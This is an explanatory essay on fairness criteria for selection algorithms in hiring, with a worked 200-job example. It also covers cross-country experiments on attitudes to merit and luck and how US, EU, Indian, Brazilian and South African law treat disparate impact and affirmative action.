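# Fairness across cultures: merit, affirmative action and the design of AI systems

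## What does it mean for a selection algorithm to be fair?

A selection algorithm is a procedure that ranks or sorts applicants for something scarce, such as a job, a university place or a loan. Modern selection algorithms fit a statistical model to the records of earlier applicants and use it to predict how new applicants will do. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers who work on algorithmic fairness study when these predictions, and the decisions people base on them, wrong someone. Hiring is one of the field's central cases. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) found that employers were adopting these tools throughout recruitment, but considered it an open question whether the tools can be less biased than low-tech alternatives.

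A rejected applicant might object that the employer treated her worse than it treated others, or that it treated her worse than she was due, regardless of how it treated anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both complaints, but notes that some scholars use the word "fairness" only for the comparative one. Nearly all the formal criteria in this field compare the results of one group or person with those of another.

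A protected group is one that discrimination law or policy singles out for protection, such as a race, sex or caste. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Legal systems test for both in different ways. Merit means the qualities the selector intends to reward, usually ability, effort or expected performance. Affirmative action, called positive action in EU and UK law, covers measures that favour members of a disadvantaged group, either in the selection or in preparation for it.

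### From old records to a decision

Suppose an employer has files on several thousand people it once hired. Each file has what the employer knew when the person applied, such as schooling, test results and years of experience, which computer scientists call features. It also has a label that records what happened later, such as whether the person met a sales target in the first year. A learning program searches for the formula that best predicts the labels from the features, and that formula gives each new applicant a score.

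The employer still has to turn scores into decisions, either by setting a cut-off or by working down the ranking until the posts are full. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan derive the best cut-off from how bad each kind of error is. If hiring someone who fails is as bad as rejecting someone who would have succeeded, the employer should accept anyone whose chance of success exceeds one half. If it is worse, the cut-off should be higher. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) stress the difference between scores and decisions. They argue that a model only predicts, and that fairness properly concerns what people then do to other people.

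Engineers can add a fairness rule at any of three points. They can alter the data before training so that the features no longer carry information about group membership. They can add the rule as a constraint during training. Or they can leave the model alone and adjust the cut-offs afterwards. This last method works even with a purchased model that the employer cannot inspect, but it explicitly uses each applicant's group.

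Deleting the column for sex or race does not make a selection algorithm fair, because other data can reveal the same information. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, describe a firm whose past hires were almost all men. Its model has no information on sex, but it has the names of universities, some of which have mostly female students. Graduates of those universities are mostly labelled "no hire" in the old records, so the model gives low scores to new graduates of the same universities, including the men. *Classification* gives an example of how weak clues add up. American women visit a certain website slightly more than men do. Visits to that site alone are useless for identifying a person's sex, but a browsing history with many such traces identifies it fairly well.

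The label a model is trained to predict can also be flawed, and a fairness rule applied later may not correct for it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health-risk tool that hospitals and insurers applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less was spent on them, and they made up only 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help. Correcting the bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%. A hiring model that predicts managers' ratings instead of work done can have the same flaw.

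### One employer, 200 jobs, four rules

Suppose an employer has 200 identical jobs and 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, where B is a protected group with a history of disadvantage. In group A 300 applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, and in group B 100 are. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is therefore 50% in A and 25% in B. The employer uses a model to score and rank all the applicants. The top 200 include 170 people from A and 30 from B. Group B's share is slightly smaller among the top 146, with 126 people from A and 20 from B. Suppose also that the employer hires only qualified people under every rule below, so that competence is not in dispute.

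If the employer hires in order of rank, 170 jobs go to applicants from A and 30 to applicants from B. Many people would call this the fair result because the employer did not use group membership as a criterion. But a qualified applicant from A had a 57% chance of getting a job, compared with 30% for a qualified applicant from B.

Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, removes that gap. (The political ideal of equality of opportunity is a much wider matter.) Writing P(hired | …) for the share of a given set of people whom the employer hires, the condition is:

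P(hired | qualified, A) = P(hired | qualified, B)

With 400 qualified applicants for 200 jobs, the common rate has to be one half, which gives 150 from A and 50 from B.

Demographic parity ignores qualification and compares whole groups:

P(hired | A) = P(hired | B)

There are 200 jobs for 1,000 applicants, so the employer hires 20% of each group, 120 from A and 80 from B.

Quantitative parity ignores the size of the groups too:

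number hired from A = number hired from B

That means 100 from each. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno et al., 2024) points out that researchers had hardly studied this rule, although it has several practical uses and is close to affirmative action.

| Rule | Hired (A/B) | Share of all applicants hired (A/B) | Share of qualified applicants hired (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
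| Score order | 170/30 | 28.3% / 7.5% | 56.7% / 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 150/50 | 25% / 12.5% | 50% / 50% |
| Demographic parity | 120/80 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 80% |
| Quantitative parity | 100/100 | 16.7% / 25% | 33.3% / 100% |

An employer that hires only qualified people cannot equalize both the groups' overall hiring rates and the hiring rates among their qualified members unless the groups have equal base rates. This is because the share of a group that it hires equals the group's base rate multiplied by the hiring rate among the group's qualified members. With base rates of 50% and 25%, equalizing either rate makes the other differ by a factor of two. Similarly, demographic and quantitative parity agree only where the groups are the same size.

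Compared with hiring in order of score, the three criteria move 20, 50 and 70 jobs from A to B. Each of those jobs goes to a qualified person from B instead of a qualified person from A with a higher score. How bad that is depends on what the difference in scores means, which the table doesn't show. Perhaps the best applicants from A really would sell more. Perhaps the employer had few files on people from B, so its model ranks them poorly. Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type "oblivious" because they can be checked using only the joint statistics of group, outcome and decision. They prove that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics.

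"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", by Hardt and colleagues, criticizes demographic parity because an employer could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. The running example assumes this problem away, but if B had only 60 qualified members, hiring 80 people from B would mean hiring at least 20 who could not do the job. The paper also objects that a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to those people, would break demographic parity wherever repayment rates differ between groups. In its case study of US credit scores, a single cut-off for everyone earned the lender more than a rule that equalized error rates, which earned more than demographic parity.

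Sasaki and colleagues mention that demographic and quantitative parity have the practical advantage that an employer can check them on the day it hires. It can't check equal opportunity that day, because nobody knows yet which applicants were qualified.

### Errors, scores and similar people

Three quantities describe the mistakes that real models make. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants the employer selects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants it rejects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

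Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, adds a condition about the unqualified to equal opportunity:

P(hired | qualified, A) = P(hired | qualified, B), and
P(hired | unqualified, A) = P(hired | unqualified, B)

The 150/50 outcome satisfies the rule, since the employer hires no unqualified people from either group. Hardt and colleagues favor the rule because perfect prediction always satisfies it, and because it shifts the burden of a poor model from the badly predicted group to the employer, who then has a reason to collect better data. The usual objection is that when base rates differ, even the most accurate model possible will generally have different error rates in the two groups, so equalizing them means predicting less accurately than possible for some people. *Classification* responds by asking who suffers from the mistakes, given that groups that are already badly off may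 face higher error rates. I find it hard to say in the abstract which side has the better argument, because much depends on whether better data are available.

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. For every score s:

P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B)

Under calibration, if 70 of every 100 applicants from A with a score of 0.7 turn out to be qualified, then 70 of every 100 from B with that score must be too. Employers often achieve this with little or no extra effort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained an ordinary model on US census data to predict income, with no fairness rule, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A regulator who insists on calibration may therefore change very little. Predictive parity, a narrower criterion, applies only to people above the cut-off and requires the same PPV in each group.

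All of these criteria compare groups, and Carey and Wu warn that they protect only the "average" member of one. Individual fairness starts from pairs of people instead. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the standard definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011): similar people should get similar treatment. In their set-up the decision-maker assigns each applicant x a set of chances M(x), here simply the chance of getting the job, and the condition is:

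D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job, and D measures how differently the employer treats them. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of getting the job may differ by at most five percentage points. A lottery that gave all 1,000 applicants a 20% chance would meet this requirement, so the definition is combined with the goal of predicting as well as possible within the limit.

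Whether an outcome is fair then depends almost entirely on how d is defined. If d is the difference in scores, the 150/50 outcome fails, because the employer hires people from B with scores at which it rejects people from A. Hiring strictly by score may also fail, since the 200th and 201st applicants may be nearly identical and only one of them gets a job. If d corrects for disadvantages that affected the scores, a list with more people from B may come closer to passing. Researchers still have not settled the question. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most work has gone into better measures of distance, while the tolerance, meaning how close two people must be to count as similar, remains under-specified.

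### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates the chance that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims held. She showed that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable under predictive parity because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

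Her argument rests on a short piece of arithmetic, which works for hiring as well. Let p be a group's base rate. The people whom the employer selects correctly make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken selections, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the mistaken selections by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

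FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Now suppose the employer uses its model earlier, to shortlist candidates for interview, and the model makes mistakes. Its PPV is 0.8 and its FNR is 0.2 in both groups.

- In group A, with p = 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The employer shortlists 240 of the 300 qualified applicants and 60 of the 300 unqualified.
- In group B, with p = 0.25, it is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 6.7%. The employer shortlists 80 of the 100 qualified applicants and 20 of the 300 unqualified.

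So a place on the shortlist is equally good evidence that an applicant is qualified in both groups, and the employer overlooks the same share of qualified people in each. But an unqualified applicant from A is three times as likely to get an interview as one from B. The employer could equalize these rates by shortlisting 40 more unqualified people from B. Then only 80 of the 140 people shortlisted from B would be qualified, PPV for B would drop to 57%, and interviewers would have a reason to take B's applicants less seriously.

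Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone draws a cut-off. They took three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Call the average for the qualified y and the average for the unqualified x. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. With the numbers of the running example, that gives one equation for each group:

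A: 300x + 300y = 300
B: 300x + 100y = 100

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 200y = 200, so y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal. Even nearly satisfying them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to a computer.

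The four outcomes in the table avoid Chouldechova's version of the problem, but only partly. The employer hires no unqualified people, so PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever the base rates, and the 150/50 outcome satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. Under that outcome, however, rejected applicants from A are more likely to be qualified than those from B. The employer turns away 450 people from A, of whom 150 (a third) are qualified, and 350 from B, of whom 50 (about 14%) are qualified.

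Psychologists studying educational tests in the 1960s and 70s used close variants of most of these criteria before machine learning researchers did. *Classification* credits Richard Darlington with showing in 1971 that four of them are incompatible outside degenerate cases.

### What the mathematics leaves open

The theorems rule out combinations of criteria, but no ranking follows from them because they contain no premise about which criterion matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Some critics hold that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness and that calibration has a special standing. They may be right, but this is an ethical claim that the identity above neither supports nor refutes.

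Bothmann and colleagues try to identify the decisions that must come before the mathematics. Following Aristotle, they take fairness to mean treating equals equally and unequals unequally. This definition leaves open what makes people equal for the task, which attributes deserve protection, and how treatment should vary with worthiness. An employer that measures worthiness by predicted sales has a reason to hire 170 and 30, while one that regards everybody above the bar as equally worthy has a reason to prefer 150 and 50. A society may also want the employer to disregard the protected attribute along with its effects, or to count it in an applicant's favour, as affirmative action does. Bothmann and colleagues treat these as political decisions, and expect judgements of fairness to differ widely between systems of norms.

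## Do people in different countries judge fairness differently?

People in different countries judge fairness differently, and they disagree most about luck. Much of the evidence comes from economists, who ask people to divide real money between strangers. A smaller group of researchers has asked the public to choose among fairness criteria for algorithms, such as equal opportunity and demographic parity, but nearly always within a single country.

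### Dividing six dollars between strangers

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest of these experiments, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026. In 2018, the polling company Gallup interviewed a representative sample of each country's population and asked each person to make a single decision. The samples included at least 1,000 people per country, with about 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. The economists posted their plan for the study, also called *Fairness Across the World* (2019), before they opened the data.

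Each interviewee decided how to split earnings between two real workers who had done the same job on an online labour market. One worker was set to receive $6 and the other nothing, with the sums adjusted for local prices. The interviewee could keep this split, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Economists call a person in this role a spectator because they have no stake in the result.

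A computer assigned the spectators at random to one of three conditions. In the luck condition, a lottery had picked the worker who would get the $6. In the merit condition, the $6 went to the more productive worker. The third condition also used a lottery, but half of any money that the spectator took from the winner disappeared. She could leave the split unchanged, pay the winner $3.60 and the other worker $1.20, or pay them $2 each.

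If x and y are the final payments, the inequality that a spectator leaves in place is:

e = |x − y| / (x + y)

For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is 1 if the winner keeps everything, 0.5 for either of the middle options and 0 for an equal split.

The economists wanted to know how common three fairness views are. A fairness view is a person's rule for sharing rewards. Egalitarians want equal shares, meritocrats accept inequality only if someone earned it, and libertarians accept it whatever its source. Each spectator saw only one condition, so her answer cannot reveal which view she holds. But because chance decided who saw which condition, the economists can compare the groups. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, give the rules:

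- egalitarians = the share who split equally under merit
- libertarians = the share who accept inequality under luck
- meritocrats = the share who accept inequality under merit, minus the share who accept it under luck

Suppose 70% of spectators in a country accept inequality when it results from merit, and 40% accept it when it results from luck. Then 30% count as egalitarians, 40% as libertarians and the remaining 30% as meritocrats.

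### Agreement about merit, disagreement about luck

In a draft presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that, across all 60 countries, basing inequality on merit rather than luck raised the inequality measure by 0.26, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05. So people generally cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of removing it. If that attitude carries over to hiring, an employer defending an unequal result will persuade more people by showing that the successful applicants earned their places than by pointing to the cost of changing it.

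The same presentation ranks the countries in each condition. In the first two columns of this table, rank 1 means spectators left the least inequality in place.

| Country | Inequality left under luck (rank of 60) | Inequality left under merit (rank of 60) | Size of the merit effect (1 = largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

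Americans and Chinese ranked next to each other when the better worker had won the money, and both were among the most willing in the world to let her keep it. They ranked 32 places apart when a lottery had decided the winner. Indian spectators ranked in the middle when merit decided and close to the Chinese when luck did. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published paper, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. By the rule above, most of them would count as libertarians.

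Norwegians undid the effects of luck more than anyone else, but merit also changed their decisions more than it did in all but three countries. These results don't quite fit their common reputation as egalitarians. "Norway isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country," Tungodden, one of the economists, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. Almås and colleagues found that meritocrats are more common in rich countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats and the logarithm of national income per head. They can't say whether living under meritocratic institutions leads people to hold meritocratic views, or whether people who hold those views build the institutions.

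Small differences in rank mean little, since most countries had only about 330 spectators in each condition. For example, an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden reversed the table's order for the United States and Norway, with a merit effect of about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. That experiment compared only those two countries and let spectators move any amount of money. In both experiments, Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every condition.

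People who share a view of fairness can still disagree about a real case if they hold different beliefs about its causes. Suppose the employer fills 200 jobs in order of score and hires 170 people from group A and 30 from group B. A meritocrat will accept this if she thinks the scores reflect ability and effort, but will object if she thinks they reflect the schools that people happened to attend. The experiment avoids this problem by telling every spectator why one worker got the money. Almås and colleagues found that people across the world tend to believe luck does more than merit to create real-world inequality.

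### Conviction or reluctance?

China's position in the 60-country experiment puzzled Belguise, Huang and Mo (*Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, 2023), because the country was selecting officials by examination as early as the 7th century and still attaches great weight to exams. They thought the experiment's design might explain it, since every spectator started from a split in which one worker got everything. A spectator who dislikes interfering in other people's affairs will leave that split alone whether luck or merit produced it, and the economists who ran the experiment will then count her as a libertarian.

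To test this, the researchers varied the starting split for 337 students at elite Chinese universities and 233 at elite French ones. Half of the students began with 12 pieces of money for the winner and none for the loser, and half began with 7 for the winner and 5 for the loser. Students who wanted a large gap would widen the 7/5 split, while those reluctant to choose would leave either split as it was.

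The Chinese students left the split alone in 34% of their decisions, and the French students in 16%. According to the regression estimates, the Chinese students left a 7/5 split alone about half the time, but a 12/0 split only about 18% of the time. Because their choices depended on how unequal the split was, inattention alone cannot explain them.

The students' concern for merit was also harder to see because some were reluctant to change the split. Over all decisions, the French students gave the loser 0.52 fewer pieces under merit than under luck. For the Chinese students the difference was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. When Belguise and colleagues excluded decisions that left the split unchanged, the differences rose to 0.83 and 0.39, both statistically significant. Chinese students who changed the split therefore did reward merit, but about half as strongly as the French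 students who changed it.

Belguise and colleagues warn that this comparison includes only students who chose to change the split. If Chinese students find it harder to interfere, those who did may have been unusually unhappy with the split and so may not represent the others. The result also depends on the starting point. Among students who changed a 12/0 split, the Chinese and the French gave losers similar amounts. Among those who changed a 7/5 split, the French nearly always moved to 6/6, while the Chinese generally made the split more unequal. Also, only the French questionnaire required students to click on the slider before continuing.

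Some arithmetic shows how far reluctance could distort the 60-country results. Let r be the share of people who leave any split alone, and let E, M and L be the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians among everyone else. Then the estimates become:

- egalitarians: (1 − r) × E
- meritocrats: (1 − r) × M
- libertarians: (1 − r) × L + r

With 30% egalitarians, 50% meritocrats, 20% libertarians and r = 0.3, an economist would estimate 21% egalitarians, 35% meritocrats and 44% libertarians, so the smallest group would look like the largest. The merit effect would also shrink by 30%. But Belguise and colleagues estimate that the merit effect in China was only about 0.02, compared with 0.26 worldwide. If Chinese people held the same views as the world on average, r would have to exceed 0.9 to produce such a small effect, which is far more than the students' 18%. The wider Chinese public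 may well be more reluctant than elite students, and reluctance may also make some people move less money than they would like, rather than none. Even so, reluctance probably explains only part of the difference.

The students don't seem to be libertarians either. Belguise and colleagues added contests in which the winner had received tutoring that the loser had not, or in which the loser had faced an obstacle. A libertarian would treat these like any other contest. The Chinese and French students both gave the loser more in these contests than when ordinary merit, or even pure luck, decided the winner. They seem to have considered an unequal contest less fair than a lottery. This result is more relevant to hiring than the lottery result, because employers often choose between people who had unequal chances to prepare and rarely choose by lot.

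Belguise and colleagues suspect that people who have little say in public decisions become unwilling to decide for others. Differences by family background give this some support. Chinese students whose fathers ran small businesses were 20 percentage points less likely than farmers' children to leave the split unchanged, though among students who changed it, the two groups redistributed similar amounts.

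### What counts as luck

Opinion surveys give a different picture of China. Urban (2025), in *Inequality acceptance in China*, summarizes a comparison of China, Germany and the United States from the *Journal of Economic Inequality*. Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, a view closer to that of Americans than Germans. Yet they supported government redistribution about as strongly as Germans did, and far more than Americans did. *Attitudes Toward Income Inequality in China* reports that, in a separate survey of 30 countries, Chinese respondents were among the most concerned about income inequality.

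These findings conflict less with the 60-country experiment than they seem to. When inequality came from merit, Americans and Chinese behaved alike there too. Science Norway's *Chinese are more right wing than Americans*, an earlier report on a survey in the same three countries, found that most people in each thought it unfair to get ahead by pure luck, though the Chinese minded it least. It put the share of libertarians in China at 20%, whereas the experiment implies a majority. Survey respondents give an opinion about society and leave any action to the government, while a spectator in the experiment must personally take money from one person and give it to another. Someone can think an inequality unfair and want the state to reduce it, yet still feel that it isn't her place to intervene.

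The word "luck" also has several meanings. In the experiments it means a lottery in which both workers had the same chance. Belguise and colleagues point out that many people consider lotteries fair, so a spectator who leaves the result alone may be respecting a fair procedure rather than approving of unearned gains in general. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. The economists plan to study whether religion explains some of the differences.

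Outside the laboratory, luck can mean being in the right place during an economic boom or having rich parents. According to *Not My Money to Touch* (2023), China's market reforms opened many chances to get rich, often through luck more than merit. In *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, Lu (2024) had American and Chinese spectators judge earnings that workers received from their parents, who had earned the money by merit or luck. The Americans were strongly averse to this kind of inequality. For selection, family background and schooling matter more than lotteries, and a country's attitude to a six-dollar draw is at best a rough guide to its attitude to background and schooling.

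The merit condition has a similar gap, because spectators learned that one worker had produced more but not why. Some may have assumed that the worker tried harder, and others that the worker had more talent, which a person does nothing to deserve.

### How early the differences appear

Children in very different societies object to getting less than a peer, but they differ over whether to accept more. In the 2015 paper *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to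 reject divisions that gave them more, and they did so at a later age. Because Uganda is in that group, it is hard to describe the difference as one between the West and everywhere else.

The sweets were a windfall, so this experiment can't show what children think about merit. Almås and colleagues report that in Norway most fifth graders are egalitarians, while most children from the seventh grade onwards are meritocrats. The researchers cannot tell whether brain development, culture or years of school marks cause the change. Schooling can have some effect. A US trial randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to pre-school or a control group, and those who attended pre-school were more egalitarian over two years after the programme ended.

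Adults in different countries also differ in how much inequality they accept between children. In *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children*, Cappelen, Falch and colleagues (2025) found that adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality between children as Norwegian adults did. More than 6,000 adults took part, each deciding whether to share out a reward that only one of two children had received for the same task (Urban 2025, *Fair or Unfair?*). Gu, Hauser and Zhu (2025) reproduced the main result in a comment on the paper. Children in Shanghai and Norway may therefore grow up among adults who respond very differently when one child gets more than another. But this experiment also began with one child having the whole reward, so reluctance to interfere may explain some of the difference.

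### Disagreement within countries

A national average can hide large minorities. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Norway and the United States and found that meritocrats made up a similar share of the population in both, less than half. But Norway had many more egalitarians, and the United States had many more libertarians. A hiring rule based on the most common view in either country would still conflict with what most people there think is fair.

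Some of these divisions are related to income and experience. Among 15-year-olds in Norway, those from families with low income and little education were more often egalitarian than the rest. Almås and colleagues cite research in which people who had been unemployed became less willing to let others keep what they had earned, and suspect that people lean towards views that make them feel better about their own position. If so, applicants helped by a selection rule will tend to disagree with those harmed by it about whether it is fair, even when they come from the same town.

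In *Fairness and support for redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) found that fairness matters to people across income groups and political camps, but that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians support very different taxes and benefits. Their data include five European countries. Beliefs about merit strongly predicted the policy preferences of meritocrats, but were much less predictive for the other two groups. Evidence that a test measures real ability may therefore persuade a meritocrat who doubted it, but it will do less to persuade an egalitarian.

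### Asking people to choose a criterion

None of these experiments involved an algorithm, and dividing a bonus between two strangers differs from choosing a rule for groups of applicants. Sasaki and colleagues asked people about such rules directly. A marketing company recruited 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States, matching each country's mix of ages and sexes. The questionnaire explained quantitative parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds in everyday words, then checked people's understanding with two quiz questions on each. The researchers analysed only the 1,532 of 4,000 people who got at least five of the eight questions right: 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 240 in France.

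These participants then chose the most suitable criterion for three cases. In the first, a manager hiring men and women wants the people who will sell the most after a year. In the second, a school gives art prizes to students, some of whom have artists as parents. In the third, a company gives awards to male and female employees.

Participants in China, France, Japan and the United States often chose equal opportunity, though the French leaned more towards quantitative parity than the others. In the running example, the choice between these two rules decides who gets 50 of the 200 jobs. The Japanese and American answers were alike, while the Chinese answers varied a lot from case to case. Sasaki and colleagues had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States.

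In the hiring case, participants' choices varied by country far more than chance would explain, but men and women did not differ significantly in the sample as a whole. The differences between countries may partly reflect other characteristics, such as education. Sixty-nine per cent of the Chinese participants had a university degree, compared with 27% of the Japanese, and graduates tended to choose equal opportunity. Sasaki and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so their results can't show how much of the difference between countries would remain among people with the same education. The education figures also contain an error, since they list 69 people who passed the quiz in a French group of 44.

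Some French participants who barely passed the quiz may have chosen quantitative parity because they misunderstood the alternatives. People who did badly on the quiz chose it more often, perhaps because they were guessing or because it is the easiest rule to grasp, and France had the lowest pass rate. Misunderstanding is unlikely to fully explain the French preference, because the Americans did almost as badly and showed no similar preference. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects French universalism, the idea that all citizens are equal members of the state. They did not test this, and a universalist might equally object to counting men and women separately.

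People's choices also depended heavily on the case. Only 30% of Americans and 40% of Japanese picked the same criterion in all three cases. Some Japanese participants rejected every criterion for the art prize because they thought a student's parents should not affect who wins. Sasaki and colleagues also review earlier surveys, mostly small and American, that had different results. In those, demographic parity was the most popular criterion for predicting crime, and equalized odds was the most popular for recruitment. Countries probably don't have a single preference that a designer could apply to every system. The survey leaves out Africa, South America and countries where most people are Muslim or Hindu, and it deliberately avoids race.

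*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, a 2019 American study by Saxena, Huang and colleagues, examined how race affects people's judgments of fair lending. Participants judged three ways to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates: giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 100% and 20%, the proportional rule gives one applicant $41,667 and the other $8,333. In a first experiment, 200 people who were not told the applicants' race tended to prefer the proportional rule. A second experiment, with 1,800 people, included race. Participants were more willing to reward a better repayment record when the applicant who had it was Black than when that applicant was white, which Saxena and colleagues interpreted as some support for affirmative action. Because a job cannot easily be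 divided, an employer could copy the proportional rule only by holding a weighted lottery.

Support for affirmative action varies much more when people judge a system that openly practises it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlaca and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,193 people judged algorithms for hiring and criminal justice. Some of the algorithms ignored group membership, some gave priority to a historically marginalized group and some gave priority to a privileged one. Participants of every political leaning approved of the algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured a privileged group, but they disagreed about those that favoured a marginalized group. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated these as highly as the algorithms that ignored group membership,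 while conservatives and members of the racial majority rated them as low as those that favoured a privileged group. Much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalized.

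## How do legal systems differ on unequal outcomes and preferential treatment?

Legislators and judges have settled disagreements about fairness in very different ways. Almost no US university may prefer an applicant because of race. A South African company with 50 or more employees must plan to employ more people from the groups that apartheid held back, and has had government targets for this since 2025. In the EU and Britain, an employer may favour a member of a disadvantaged group mainly to break a tie. India and Brazil reserve large numbers of public jobs and university places for such groups.

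| Jurisdiction | Are unequal outcomes unlawful without intent? | May an institution prefer a disadvantaged group? | Which groups count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In employment, yes, unless the employer shows business necessity | By race, no in university admissions and rarely in hiring | Every race and both sexes, majorities included |
| European Union | Yes, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule | Yes, between equally qualified candidates, with exceptions for individuals | Sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, to differing degrees |
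| Great Britain | Yes, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule | Yes, as a tie-break | Nine protected characteristics |
| India | Against the state, yes, since 2021 | Yes, and the state does so on a large scale | Listed castes and tribes, other "backward classes" and the poor |
| Brazil | For race, yes, under a treaty | Federal universities and ministries must | Black, brown and Indigenous people, state-school pupils and others |
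| South Africa | Yes, if the discrimination is unfair | Larger employers must | Black people, women and people with disabilities |

### Unequal outcomes that nobody intended

The idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects comes from the United States. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements less often than white ones, and neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". The judgment, which appears in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke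 Power Company*, also rejects preference for any group, minority or majority. The Court wanted employers to remove unnecessary barriers but did not require them to hire in proportion to population.

The US Constitution gives no similar protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. The ban on disparate impact therefore rests on statutes. Congress last rewrote the one for employment in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes the resulting procedure:

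1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose the employer with 200 jobs hires in order of score, and rejected applicants from group B sue. At the first step, they can cite the result that 170 people were hired from A and 30 from B. The employer will answer that the scores predict sales. The applicants might then propose a lottery among all 400 qualified people, which would on average hire 150 from A and 50 from B. The case would depend on whether the scores distinguish good salespeople from adequate ones, or only qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

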